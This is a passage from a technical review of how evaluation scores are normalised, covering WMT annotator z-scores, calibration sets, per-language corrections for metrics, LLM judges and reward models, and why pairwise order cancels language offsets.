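If z-scores corrected only for annotators, deleting one system from the data would leave the others in the same order. Knowles tested this on 46 rankings from 2018 to 2020. For 21 rankings, annotators had scored isolated sentences, and each task had included nearly every system. For the other 25, they had scored sentences in document context. Knowles deleted some scores, recomputed all the z-scores, and checked whether the order of the remaining systems had changed. Knowles also checked the clusters, which are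 the groups WMT forms by dividing a ranking wherever a statistical test finds a reliable gap.

| Deleted scores | Order changed, isolated sentences | Order changed, document context | Clusters changed, isolated sentences | Clusters changed, document context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
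| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

Deleting scores also leaves less data, which might by itself make rankings less stable. So Knowles also tried keeping every score but dividing those of the human translations by a number between 1.25 and 10, as if a worse system had taken their place. The rankings with document context again changed more often than the isolated-sentence rankings. The isolated-sentence rankings also began to change when the divisor was large, because even there the proportions of the systems were not exactly equal.

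Some changes affected published conclusions. In the 2020 English–German competition, AFRL scored slightly higher than PROMT, but the difference was not reliable. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.25 or 1.5 made AFRL reliably better than PROMT, and dividing them by 2 made PROMT reliably better than AFRL, although both systems' raw scores stayed the same. In that year's Chinese–English competition, WMT had declared VolcTrans better than all its rivals, but that lead disappeared as the human translations' scores fell.

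The counts in the table make the problem look larger than it usually was, because they include every swap, and many swaps were between two systems of nearly equal quality. The test also can't show that raw scores would have been better. A system's raw average depends only on its own scores, so deleting a competitor never changes the order of the others, but raw averages don't correct for differences in annotators' leniency. Knowles showed that z-scores depend on the mix of material in each task. Whether that does more damage than uncorrected leniency depends on how unequal the mixes are and how much the annotators differ.

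Raw scores and z-scores share another weakness in these data. Some documents were hard for nearly all systems and others were easy, and the random draw did not guarantee that annotators scored every system on every document. A system could rank lower because it was scored on harder documents. Knowles suggested that WMT should at least score all systems on the same documents.

### Calibration sets

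Knowles also suggested a calibration set, a fixed batch of translations that every annotator scores in addition to their own share. Each annotator's mean and standard deviation on this batch are then used to normalise all of their scores. The two sets in the equation above are then the same, so q drops out and the difference between the means is a difference between annotators.

WMT collected such sets for six language pairs in 2022, each with up to 100 sentences, and Knowles and Lo analysed the results. Annotators differed in ways that z-scores can correct. One English–Japanese annotator never gave a score below 52, while most of the others scored some of the same sentences under 25.

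Z-normalisation could not correct other differences between annotators. Some placed nearly all their scores next to the marks printed along the slider, effectively using five or seven values instead of 101. One used only the scores from 83 to 87. Annotators also disagreed about which translations were better. The median Spearman correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.25 for English–Japanese, with a range from −0.10 to 0.69, and 0.14 for English–Chinese. With correlations this low, much of the disagreement is not due to differences in leniency or spread.

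Knowles and Lo also measured the effect of using a separate mean for each task. Raw scores and z-scores should rank one annotator's sentences in the same order, since the same person gave all the scores. With separate task means, the Spearman correlation between the two was above 0.9 for most annotators but fell to 0.76 in the extreme cases. Taking the mean from the calibration set, or from all of an annotator's scores, restores the correlation to 1.

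A calibration set takes up a larger share of an annotator's work when they score little else. The median English–Chinese annotator scored 3,600 further sentences, so a calibration set of 100 was less than 3% of their work. For English–Japanese, the median was 800 and the share was 11%. The method also assumes that annotators score the calibration set the same way they score everything else. Knowles and Lo found that annotators' scoring ranges and habits mostly carried over, but the set contained no damaged translations, so it could not show how annotators use the bottom of the scale.

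### Giving one annotator every version

As a different remedy, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the same annotator score all systems' translations of a document. The translations of that document are then scored with equal leniency, and each system gets the same mix of documents.

To test this, the team had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, on 181 documents per language pair. A formula turned the errors into scores. Three annotators scored every translation, which let the team simulate many smaller studies by choosing whose score to use for each translation.

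The researchers judged each way of running a study by its stable ranking probability, which is the share of pairs of simulated studies run that way in which the second study agrees with the first. The second study agrees if it gives the same order for every pair of systems between which the first found a statistically significant difference, whether or not its own differences are significant. A single reversal counts as failure. They chose this strict measure because most systems differ so much that less strict measures hardly vary.

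Giving one annotator all the translations of a document roughly doubled this probability for English–German, compared with assigning translations at random. Giving each annotator an equal number of translations from each system, but of different documents, also helped, though generally less.

The researchers then compared z-scores with raw scores and two other corrections. Z-scores gave the most stable rankings. However, when one annotator scored all versions of a document, the gain was modest for English–Chinese and small for English–German once a study had many documents. As with parallel data, when an annotator scores systems on the same documents, dividing by the annotator's standard deviation can change the order of the systems, but subtracting the annotator's mean can't.

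Z-scores helped much more when translations went to annotators at random, and for English–Chinese they could make up for the lack of grouping. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly because z-scores help most in studies that don't follow their other recommendations.

That result seems to contradict Knowles, who found z-scores harmful when annotators see different systems. The difference is probably due largely to how much material each annotator's mean is based on. In a simulated English–German study using all 181 documents, each of the seven annotators would score about 390 translated documents, enough for random assignment to give everyone a similar mix. A WMT task with about 70 sentences might contain only seven documents, so its mean depends heavily on which systems translated them.

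A more stable ranking could also be less accurate, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a method that removed the same real difference every time would be perfectly stable.

Knowles and Lo rejected having one annotator score every version, because reading the same content repeatedly is tiring. Riley and colleagues' annotators did score up to 15 versions of each document, but they were experienced professionals, and crowd workers may do worse.

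### What WMT does now

By 2025 WMT was ranking systems by the plain average of their human scores. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes no z-score step. For most language pairs, annotators marked errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Each task covered several systems, every passage received two annotations, and a paired statistical test compared systems on the same passages. Every annotator also completed one fixed control task, which works like a calibration set. The organisers say this task lets them model annotators' bias, but they left it out of the ranking formula.

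With plain averages, a system's result still depends partly on which annotators happen to score it. Forty annotators shared the English–Japanese work, and their scores on the control task correlated at only 0.28. Averaging 378 scores per system reduces the effect of any one annotator without removing it.

The same competition did normalise scores from automated evaluators. The organisers combined up to five of these evaluators, including two judges, to choose which systems would go to human annotators. They subtracted the median over all systems from each system's score, then divided by the distance between the best score and the 25th percentile, so that a few very bad systems would not distort the scale. These evaluators had scored every system on the whole test set, which the annotators could not do.

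In 2026 WMT changed how annotators see the translations. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a method that shows several translations of a document side by side, with a written description of what each range of scores means. Annotators took 54 seconds per passage with three translations on the screen, down from 78 with one. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. The researchers rank systems by simple averages and consider correcting the scores afterwards unnecessary.

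Showing translations side by side brings back a little of the old bias, since a translation scored about 0.5 points lower when a stronger one was on the screen. Zouhar and colleagues call this effect negligible, and selecting the other translations at random evens it out. But with three translations on the screen, their top two systems were only 0.6 points apart, so the effect could matter if the selection were not random.

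WMT (2026) planned to evaluate all systems submitted to its 2026 competition side by side, and its page on automated quality evaluation (WMT, 2026) names contrastive ESA as the method. A third page (WMT, 2026) describes a procedure that samples weaker systems less and less as the evaluation proceeds. The references of *Hy-MT3* (2026) list the findings paper, published in October, with the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". Sampling weaker systems less saves effort on systems that have no chance of winning, but systems no longer have equal coverage. If annotators' z-scores were calculated from such data, those who worked late would have seen better translations on average, and normalisation would wrongly treat their higher means as leniency.

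### Coverage in AI evaluation

Automated evaluators avoid much of this problem because they can score every response, as the reward models in the Cambridge study of 23 languages did. Human annotators also adjust their standards to the responses they have already seen, which an automated judge can't do if it grades each response in a separate call.

The advantage disappears if evaluators cover different languages. In the Cambridge study, the judges' average grades were 3.71 for Hindi, 3.51 for Greek, 3.25 for English and 3.23 for French. Suppose two equally lenient judges would both give these averages, but one grades only Hindi and Greek and the other only English and French. Z-normalisation sets each judge's mean to zero. Hindi is 0.10 points above the first judge's mean of 3.61, and English is 0.01 above the second's mean of 3.24, so the 0.46-point difference between Hindi and English shrinks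 to 0.09, even before dividing by the standard deviations.

A calibration set of a few hundred responses in all four languages, graded by both judges, would fix this. Grading it is little extra work for automated evaluators. The shared responses need to resemble the rest, though, because a judge's severity depends on the task.

Coverage can also differ between datasets. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) tested language models in 15 languages on five legal and two general datasets, using a single judge for the open-ended answers. Few datasets covered the same languages. To chart all the results, the researchers averaged each model's scores in each language and z-normalised these averages within each dataset. They warn that languages found only in harder datasets may be penalised more strongly, and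 that this makes z-scores less suitable for combining results across tasks.

The warning applies most directly to a single mean taken over all datasets, since a language tested only on hard questions would then fall below that mean. Subtracting each dataset's own mean removes any difficulty that affects all languages equally. The problem from Knowles's example remains, because a language's z-score depends on which other languages the dataset contains.

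The study's own figures show how large this effect can be. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an accuracy of 67% in Bulgarian. This was close to the average of the six languages tested, so its z-score was −0.17. Thai was lowest, at 56%. Without Thai, the mean would rise and the standard deviation would fall by more than half, giving the same 67% a z-score of −1.46.

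When a dataset has only two languages, their z-scores are always 1 and −1, however far apart the original scores are. The law-exam dataset LEXam has questions in English and German. On the open questions, the judge gave Gemini 1.5 Flash an average of 3.71 in English and 2.77 in German, and gave the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.14 and 3.62. The gap fell from 0.94 points to 0.52, but the z-scores are 1 for English and −1 for German both times. Ioannou and colleagues chose z-scores for this chart partly because rescaling each dataset's scores to run from 0 to 1 always puts one of two languages at 0 and the other at 1, but z-scores have the same flaw.

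Neither the raw difference between English and German on LEXam nor that difference divided by the spread of individual responses' scores depends on any other language. But both measures describe only LEXam. English is the only language tested on all seven datasets, so no comparison between two languages can use all of them.

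## The case for standardising within each language

Normalising each language's scores with that language's own mean removes any difference between the languages' averages. Some researchers do this on purpose because they assume the same content deserves the same score in every language. They treat the difference as measurement error and remove it before averaging scores across languages or applying a threshold.

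The formula is the one for the ordinary z-score, except that each language ℓ has its own mean and standard deviation:

$$z_{\ell i} = \frac{s_{\ell i} - m_\ell}{d_\ell}$$

On parallel data, $m_\ell$ is the evaluator's overall mean plus the language offset, so subtracting it removes both. Dividing by $d_\ell$ removes differences in the spread of scores between languages.

Standardising within each language does no harm when nobody needs to compare languages. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) describes the automatic ranking that began WMT's 2024 competition. The ranking used two metrics, which are automatic evaluators of translations. For each language pair, the organisers rescaled each metric's scores to run from 1 to the number of systems, then averaged the two metrics. The rescaling hides whether systems translate better into one language than another, but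 that doesn't matter for ranking systems within one language pair.

### Translations with the same number of errors

Testing whether a metric treats languages equally requires translations that are equally good in each language. *XQ-MEval* (2026) creates them by damaging good translations. The researchers started with 102 English sentences and their translations into Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. GPT-4o introduced serious errors one at a time, by adding information, omitting it, mistranslating a phrase or leaving one in English. Native speakers rejected any change that was not a real error or that altered the rest of the sentence. Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had one reviewer each, and the other languages had two.

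The researchers combined up to five of these errors in a sentence. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard scheme for marking translation errors, deducts 5 points for each serious error. A French translation and a Sinhala translation with three serious errors each would therefore lose the same 15 points.

All nine metrics used to score the damaged translations gave different languages different scores for the same number of errors. COMET, a metric trained to predict human ratings, gave translations with one error an average of 86.5 in French and 92.6 in Japanese. A second error lowered its score by 3.2 to 6.2 points, depending on the language, so the gap between French and Japanese is about as large as the largest of these drops.

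The researchers summarise the differences with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the nine languages' averages divided by their mean. It rises from 2.5% with one error to 7.6% with five for COMET, and from 10.0% to 28.7% for the related metric xCOMET. It rises with every added error for all nine metrics except the two versions of MetricX. The coefficient is less useful for comparing metrics, because it depends on where a metric's zero lies.

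Metrics also differ in which languages they score higher. On translations with five errors, COMET gives Sinhala the highest average of the nine languages and xCOMET gives it the lowest. A correction therefore has to be fitted separately for each evaluator.

Equal error counts only approximate equal quality. For example, a phrase left in English may bother a reader of Sinhala more than a reader of German. But the researchers also looked at real English–German and English–Russian translations that human annotators had marked for errors. Metrics also gave these two languages different scores at similar levels of human-rated quality, so the artificial errors are not the only cause of the difference.

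### Language-specific Global Normalization

*XQ-MEval* proposes a remedy called Language-specific Global Normalization. For each metric and language, the researchers draw 102 translations at random from each of six quality levels, from no errors to five. They compute the mean and standard deviation of the metric's scores for these 612 translations, repeat the draw ten times, and average the results. They use the averaged mean and standard deviation to convert every score for that metric and language into a z-score, then average each translation system's z-scores over all languages.

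A simplified version of the calculation, using only COMET's average scores for one to five errors, shows what each step does:

| Errors | French, raw | Sinhala, raw | French, minus mean | Sinhala, minus mean | French, z | Sinhala, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 92.5 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 89.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 74.5 | 85.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
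| 4 | 69.7 | 82.8 | −5.5 | −3.2 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 5 | 64.8 | 79.6 | −10.4 | −6.4 | −1.35 | −1.41 |

In the raw scores, a Sinhala translation with five errors scores higher than a French one with three. Subtracting each language's mean brings the two languages' scores together in the middle of the range, but French still scores 4 points lower at five errors because each error lowers the score more in French. Dividing by each language's standard deviation corrects this, and the z-scores differ by less than 0.1 at every error count.

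To test the method, the researchers assembled ten artificial translation systems from the damaged translations, giving each system a chosen quality. They measured how well each metric's ranking of the systems matched the intended one, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. They repeated this 100 times and also ran a finer test on individual translations. With all nine languages, the results were:

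| Metric | Systems, raw | Systems, normalised | Translations, raw | Translations, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| COMET | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| xCOMET | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| CometKiwi-23 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

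Every metric improved slightly. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so COMET's rise from 0.89 to 0.93 means it put about 1.6 pairs in the wrong order instead of 2.5.

The gain in ranking systems comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose systems A and B both have scores in the same L languages. The difference between their average z-scores is

$$\bar z_A - \bar z_B = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\frac{\bar s_{A\ell} - \bar s_{B\ell}}{d_\ell}$$

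The language means cancel when systems are compared, as an annotator's mean does when the annotator scores every system. Dividing by each language's standard deviation, however, changes the weight of each language. In COMET's raw average, an error in French counts for more than an error in Sinhala, and after the division they count about equally. The intended ranking also counts errors equally in all languages, so this test favours the adjustment.

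### Where the constants come from

The constants and the artificial systems come from the same pool of damaged translations, based on the same 102 sentences, so the test shows how well the method works when the constants fit the material closely. Whether these constants would suit other kinds of text, such as legal contracts or chat messages, cannot be determined from this test.

In their one check on outside material, the researchers applied the constants for CometKiwi-23 to real systems' translations from English into German and Spanish, which human annotators had marked for errors. Most of the Spanish translations had few errors, so the researchers used only German translations with few errors too. The correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.45 to 0.47. This is weak evidence, because it involves one metric and two languages for which human-marked training data is available.

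The balanced reference set matters more than the formula. Each language contributes the same number of translations at each quality level, so two languages' mean scores cannot differ because one has better translations. If the researchers had instead normalised each language with the scores of the systems they were ranking, whose translations have no known quality levels, a language that all the systems translated badly would have had the same average as the others.

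### Subtracting language offsets

Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler correction on the four reward models in their Cambridge study of 23 languages. For each model and split, they subtracted each language's offset from the scores in that language and left the spread unchanged.

They judged the result by the acceptance rate, the share of responses that score above a fixed threshold, here the median score over all languages. The table gives the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

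| Split | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

Subtracting a language's offset from its scores is equivalent to giving that language its own threshold. If b is the offset and T the common threshold, a corrected score s − b exceeds T exactly when the raw score s exceeds T + b. A developer can therefore keep the raw scores and raise the threshold for languages that the evaluator scores highly.

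Another way to set language-specific thresholds is to accept the same share of responses in each language. For the smaller Skywork model on Safety, the threshold that accepts half the responses is −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. A single threshold between the two would accept fewer than half the English responses and more than half the Hindi ones.

The study also reports that the correction removed 100% of the variance between the language means, and takes this as confirmation that a single number per language captures the differences perfectly. But the result follows from the definition of the offset. If $m_\ell$ is the mean in one language and m the mean over all languages, the corrected mean is

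$$m_\ell - (m_\ell - m) = m$$

Every language ends up with the same mean, so there is no variance left between them. Random numbers would give the same 100%.

Equal means do not guarantee equal acceptance rates, so the fall in the acceptance gap is a real result. But Zhou and colleagues estimated the offsets from the same scores they corrected. Each offset for a split is estimated from 100 responses and includes some chance variation, which the correction also removes from these scores. On new responses, that chance part would add error instead.

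In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six judges score the output of AI coding agents on 55 software tasks, with the prompts in eight languages. The order of the judges by average score depended on the language. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o averaged 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish.

The researchers' correction, double centring, removes the part of a judge's average that is specific to the judge and language together:

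$$c = (m_{\text{judge, language}} - m_{\text{judge}}) - (m_{\text{language}} - m_{\text{all}})$$

The four means are those of one judge in one language, that judge in all languages, all judges in that language, and all judges in all languages. The correction c is therefore the judge's language offset minus the average offset of all the judges. When Mahmood and colleagues estimated and tested the correction on the same tasks, the order of the judges was identical in all eight languages, giving an average Kendall's τ of 1, which is also true by construction. The correction still worked on tasks that they had left out of the estimation, where τ was 0.902, compared with 0.650 for raw scores. The held-out figure is the one that describes the correction's performance.

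### What remains after subtraction

Reward scores differ between languages in their spread as well as their mean. After Zhou and colleagues subtracted the language means, the standard deviation was 4.69 in Persian, 4.70 in Turkish and Hindi, and 5.92 in English. It was between 4.88 and 5.39 for 17 of the 23 languages.

Dividing by each language's standard deviation would correct this, but whether that changes any decisions depends on the threshold. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve. If the threshold is at the mean, half of each language's responses exceed it, whatever the spread. If the threshold is 6 points above the mean, 10.0% of the Persian responses and 15.5% of the English ones exceed it. After division, equal shares of the Persian and English responses would exceed any given threshold. The study's threshold was the median, so differences in spread probably explain little of the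 remaining 11.6-point gap, unless the scores are lopsided.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback. If the evaluator's Persian scores are close together because it barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones, dividing by such a small number enlarges its mistakes along with the real differences.

The language-by-item interaction is harder to correct. If a model scores one response unusually high in Korean and another unusually low, a single mean and standard deviation for Korean cannot correct both. The interaction accounts for an average of 18.8% of the remaining variance across the four reward models, ranging from 10.8% for BTRM to 25.3% for the larger Skywork model.

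A small part of this interaction comes from differences in spread. If English scores are more spread out, good responses gain extra points in English and bad ones lose extra points, which the calculation counts as interaction. Judging by the standard deviations above, this accounts for less than half a percentage point of the 18.8%, so dividing by the standard deviation would leave nearly all of the interaction in place.

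The interaction may still explain much of the remaining acceptance gap. Even if every language had the same mean and spread, its acceptance rate would depend on how the interaction affected its 100 responses. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of 23 rates would be about 10 points, according to a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores and interactions that are independent across languages. Most of the 11.6-point gap could therefore be due to the small number of items, and that part would shrink if more were used. If the offsets came from one set of 100 items and the test from another, the expected gap would be about 14 points by the same calculation.

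### When the content is not parallel

Standardising within each language is safest when the reference set is parallel. In ordinary use, people ask different questions in different languages, and an AI assistant may answer better in some languages than in others. The mean score in a language then reflects both the evaluator's offset and the quality of the responses. Knowles described the same problem for annotators who score different sentences.

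Suppose a judge scores Hindi 0.5 points higher than English on parallel data, and an assistant's everyday answers average 3.4 in Hindi and 3.6 in English. Subtracting each language's own mean from the everyday scores makes both averages zero, which hides the difference in quality. The raw averages understate the difference, at 0.2 points. Subtracting the 0.5 points found on parallel data from the Hindi average gives 2.9, so the difference becomes 0.7 points in favour of English, assuming the judge favours Hindi by the same amount on everyday answers.

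Thresholds that accept a fixed share of responses in each language have the same weakness. If 10% of the English responses and 30% of the Hindi ones are harmful, accepting half of each treats the two sets as equally safe.

Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, estimate their offsets in advance. They train a model by having it answer each question in several languages and rewarding answers that resemble a reference answer in meaning. The measure of resemblance gives different scores to equivalent texts, depending on the pair of languages. For each pair, the researchers therefore average the scores of reference answers and their machine translations, using 30 examples. During training they compute

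$$r = s - \lambda(\mu_{\text{pair}} - \mu_{\text{ref}})$$

where s is the raw score, $\mu_{\text{pair}}$ the average for that language pair, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ the average over all pairs, and λ the strength of the correction. In one example, a Korean answer initially scored slightly higher than a Chinese one, 0.937 against 0.934. After the correction the Chinese answer was ahead, 0.926 to 0.905. Since the offsets come from equivalent texts, a better answer can still earn a higher reward in any language.

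Guo and colleagues also tried replacing each raw score with its rank among earlier scores for the same language pair, which corrects for the whole shape of the distribution. On a small Qwen model, the average benchmark result was 31.92 with ranks, 32.15 with mean subtraction, and 30.42 with a standard training method that uses one language per question. The comparison does not include the new method with uncorrected scores, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the correction.

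Offsets also need to match the task. In the Cambridge study, the larger Skywork model gives English the highest average of the 23 languages on Reasoning and the lowest on Safety. In normalised scores, English is about 0.35 above the average language on Reasoning and 0.64 below it on Safety. Applying the Reasoning correction to Safety would put English 0.99 below average. A developer who corrects scores in ordinary use therefore has to know each response's language and the kind of request it answers. Automatic language identification can fail on text that mixes languages.

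Even with perfectly parallel data, offsets only move every language to the evaluator's average over the languages in the set, which could be too high or too low. Double centring does not remove any shift that all judges share in a language. Mahmood and colleagues note that correcting such a shift requires an outside standard, such as human ratings, and that their correction can erase real differences in how well judges handle particular languages.

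They also report that, on a sample from Gureja and colleagues' translated benchmark, double centring raised a five-judge panel's agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. The panel decided by averaging the five judges' score differences between the preferred and rejected responses. But in each language, the corrections for the five judges add up to zero, so they cannot change that average. The reported gain must therefore come from something other than the correction as described.

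## The case for comparing only the order of responses

To correct a language offset, a developer needs parallel data and must know the language and task of each response. The developer can avoid this correction by using scores only to rank responses to the same prompt in the same language, never comparing a Hindi score with an English one.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used to pick good outputs only has to match the true reward "up to a monotonic transformation", meaning any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. The paper calls this goal order consistency and notes that it may be easier to achieve than accurate preference probabilities.

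### Why the offset cancels in a pair

Let q be the score a response would get if language made no difference. Suppose that in language ℓ the evaluator stretches this score by a positive factor a and adds an offset b:

$$s_{\ell i} = a_\ell\, q_i + b_\ell$$

For two responses in the same language, the difference is

$$s_{\ell 1} - s_{\ell 2} = a_\ell\,(q_1 - q_2)$$

Subtracting the scores of two responses in the same language cancels the offset, and a positive factor cannot change the sign of the difference, so the same response wins in every language. The size of the difference still depends on the language, so a 2-point win in Hindi may not equal a 2-point win in English. If the two responses are in different languages, the offsets don't cancel.

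The language-by-item interaction doesn't cancel either. If an evaluator underrates one of the two responses in Korean only, the order can flip in Korean. Comparing order therefore works best when these interactions are small relative to the difference in quality.

### An early example

In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared answers within the same language to avoid language offsets. They wanted to use a small Llama model's own answers to improve it, given that it answered better in English than in other languages. The model answered each instruction in English and in another language, then translated each answer into the other language. In each language, they trained the model to prefer the answer originally written in English. This assumes, for example, that an English answer translated into Russian is better than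 one the model writes directly in Russian.

The researchers first had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 0 to 10. The average was 9.60 in English and 2.21 in Russian, but they recognised that GPT-4 might grade the two languages differently. When GPT-4o graded the same answers, the averages were 9.68 in English and 4.51 in Russian, so changing the judge reduced the gap from 7.39 points to 5.17.

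They then compared answers within each language. In Russian, the model's own answers averaged 2.21, and those translated from English averaged 7.75. When GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, it preferred the one translated from English in 57% of Spanish pairs and 79% of Japanese pairs. The model sometimes answered Russian and Japanese prompts in the wrong language, so some of these comparisons were between languages. The wrong-language answers probably also lowered the model's Russian average.

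The training itself used only the order of the two responses in each pair. After two rounds, the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in five languages rose from 14.7% to 22.2%.

### Similar accuracy, different acceptance rates

Pairwise accuracy measures how well an evaluator orders responses. In the Cambridge study of 23 languages, Zhou and colleagues computed it for the Chat and Safety splits. The eight evaluators averaged from 80.0% (Aya Expanse) to 90.9% (BTRM). They describe accuracy as uniformly above 90%, but seven of the evaluators average below 90%, and URM orders only 56% of Hebrew Chat pairs correctly.

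The researchers compared these figures with acceptance rates under the median threshold, which they set on held-out data for each evaluator and split. Because the responses are parallel, every language would have the same acceptance rate if language had no effect on scores.

The largest average gap in the reward models' acceptance rates was 43.0 percentage points, on Chat-Hard before any correction. The two later judges also had sizeable gaps, of 14.0 and 19.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 29.7 and 32.7 points for Qwen3-32B.

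Acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even where pairwise accuracy exceeded 95%. But only 22 of the 184 combinations of reward model, language and split are that accurate, and 19 of them are BTRM on Chat, so the 34-point figure is mostly evidence about one model on everyday requests.

The smaller Skywork model gives a clearer example on Safety:

| Language | Pairwise accuracy | Acceptance rate |
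|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | 87% | 67% |

The model orders pairs well in both languages, but accepts almost three times as many responses in Ukrainian. Since the responses are translations of each other, at least 44% of them must pass in Ukrainian and fail in English.

One prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, the model scores a response that challenges this premise above one that accepts it. But the accepting response scores −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so a threshold of 0 would block only the English version. Zhou and colleagues report that their median threshold also blocked only the English version. This is hard to reconcile with the model's median Safety scores in English and Hindi, which are both below −13 and suggest a threshold low enough to pass both versions.

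### Why z-normalisation changes neither result

Let T be the median threshold for one model and split, and let m and d be the mean and standard deviation of the model's scores on that split, over all languages. Because d is positive,

$$s > T \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{s-m}{d} > \frac{T-m}{d}$$

Z-normalisation keeps all the scores in order, so the right-hand side of the second inequality is the median of the z-scores. The threshold moves with the scores, so the same responses pass as before. The Skywork model still accepts 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

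Pairwise accuracy also stays at 93% and 87%, because the difference between two z-scores is the raw difference divided by d. A developer could set the threshold at z = 0 instead of the median, but this is the same as setting it at the raw mean m for every language.

Standardising within each language changes acceptance rates but not pairwise accuracy, because both responses in a pair are standardised using the same mean and standard deviation. Pairwise accuracy therefore can't show whether either kind of normalisation has made scores more comparable across languages.

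### Which uses need only order

Order is enough to pick the best of two or more answers to the same prompt in the same language, or to build preference pairs for training.

Some reinforcement learning methods also cancel the offset, although they use the size of score differences as well as the order. In the training on Indian languages that *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes, the reward for each answer counts relative to μ, the mean reward of the other answers in its group. If every reward r in the group contains the same offset b, then

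$$(r_i + b) - (\mu_{-i} + b) = r_i - \mu_{-i}$$

This fails if the answers in a group are in different languages, because the model could get a higher reward by switching to a language with a higher offset. The training in that paper also rewards answers in the target language's script, which discourages switching.

A filter needs score levels because it usually receives one response at a time and has nothing to compare it with. Separate thresholds for each language reduce the gap in acceptance rates, but they depend on identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English. Under the English threshold, the acceptance rate was 75% instead of the intended 50%.

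A filter could create its own pairs by also scoring a standard refusal in the same language and accepting only responses that score higher. The offset would cancel, but the evaluator would have to score a second response to each prompt, and any quirk in how it scores the refusal in one language would affect every decision in that language.

Reward levels also need to be comparable if training pools rewards across languages, for example by subtracting one average from a batch of Hindi and English answers. Otherwise, the answers in the language with the higher offset would look better than they are.

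The order of responses only partly shows whether a model is better in English than in Russian. Before training, Yang and colleagues' model won 24.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo in English and 7.8% in Russian. It was further behind GPT-4 Turbo in Russian, but the win rates don't show how good either model's Russian was.

### Whether the order is the same in every language

The best-known evidence that judges are inconsistent across languages comes from verdicts on single answers. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on five tasks in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judges marked each reference answer as correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. A language offset alone can change such verdicts, even if the judge would order every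 pair of answers the same way in all languages.

Kappa can also be low when nearly all verdicts agree. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers, all of which were correct, yet its kappa was 0.14. With so many acceptances, two languages would agree 95.4% of the time by chance, so this kappa implies actual agreement of about 96.1%. If only half the verdicts had been acceptances, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

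Liu, Fan and Fu's later paper, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), avoids this problem by including as many wrong answers as right ones. They found a kappa of 0.95 across 23 languages for GPT-6.1, 0.81 for Jev and 0.63 for Qwen3.8-27B. Jev is a model that outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of text. Because the test changed, these figures are a poor measure of progress since 2025, but they show that a strong recent judge can give nearly the same verdicts in every language tested.

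Jev was less consistent in most low-resource languages, mainly because it accepted wrong answers there that it had rejected in English. An upward shift in its probabilities, with the threshold fixed at 0.5, would have this effect. Qwen mostly erred by rejecting right answers.

A separate test in five languages shows that a judge can order responses well but have a poor threshold. The judges decided whether source passages supported a sentence. On a measure that depends only on order, Jev scored 81.0 and Qwen 82.0, where 50 is chance. With a threshold of 0.5, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences) was 69.0% for Jev and 74.1% for Qwen.

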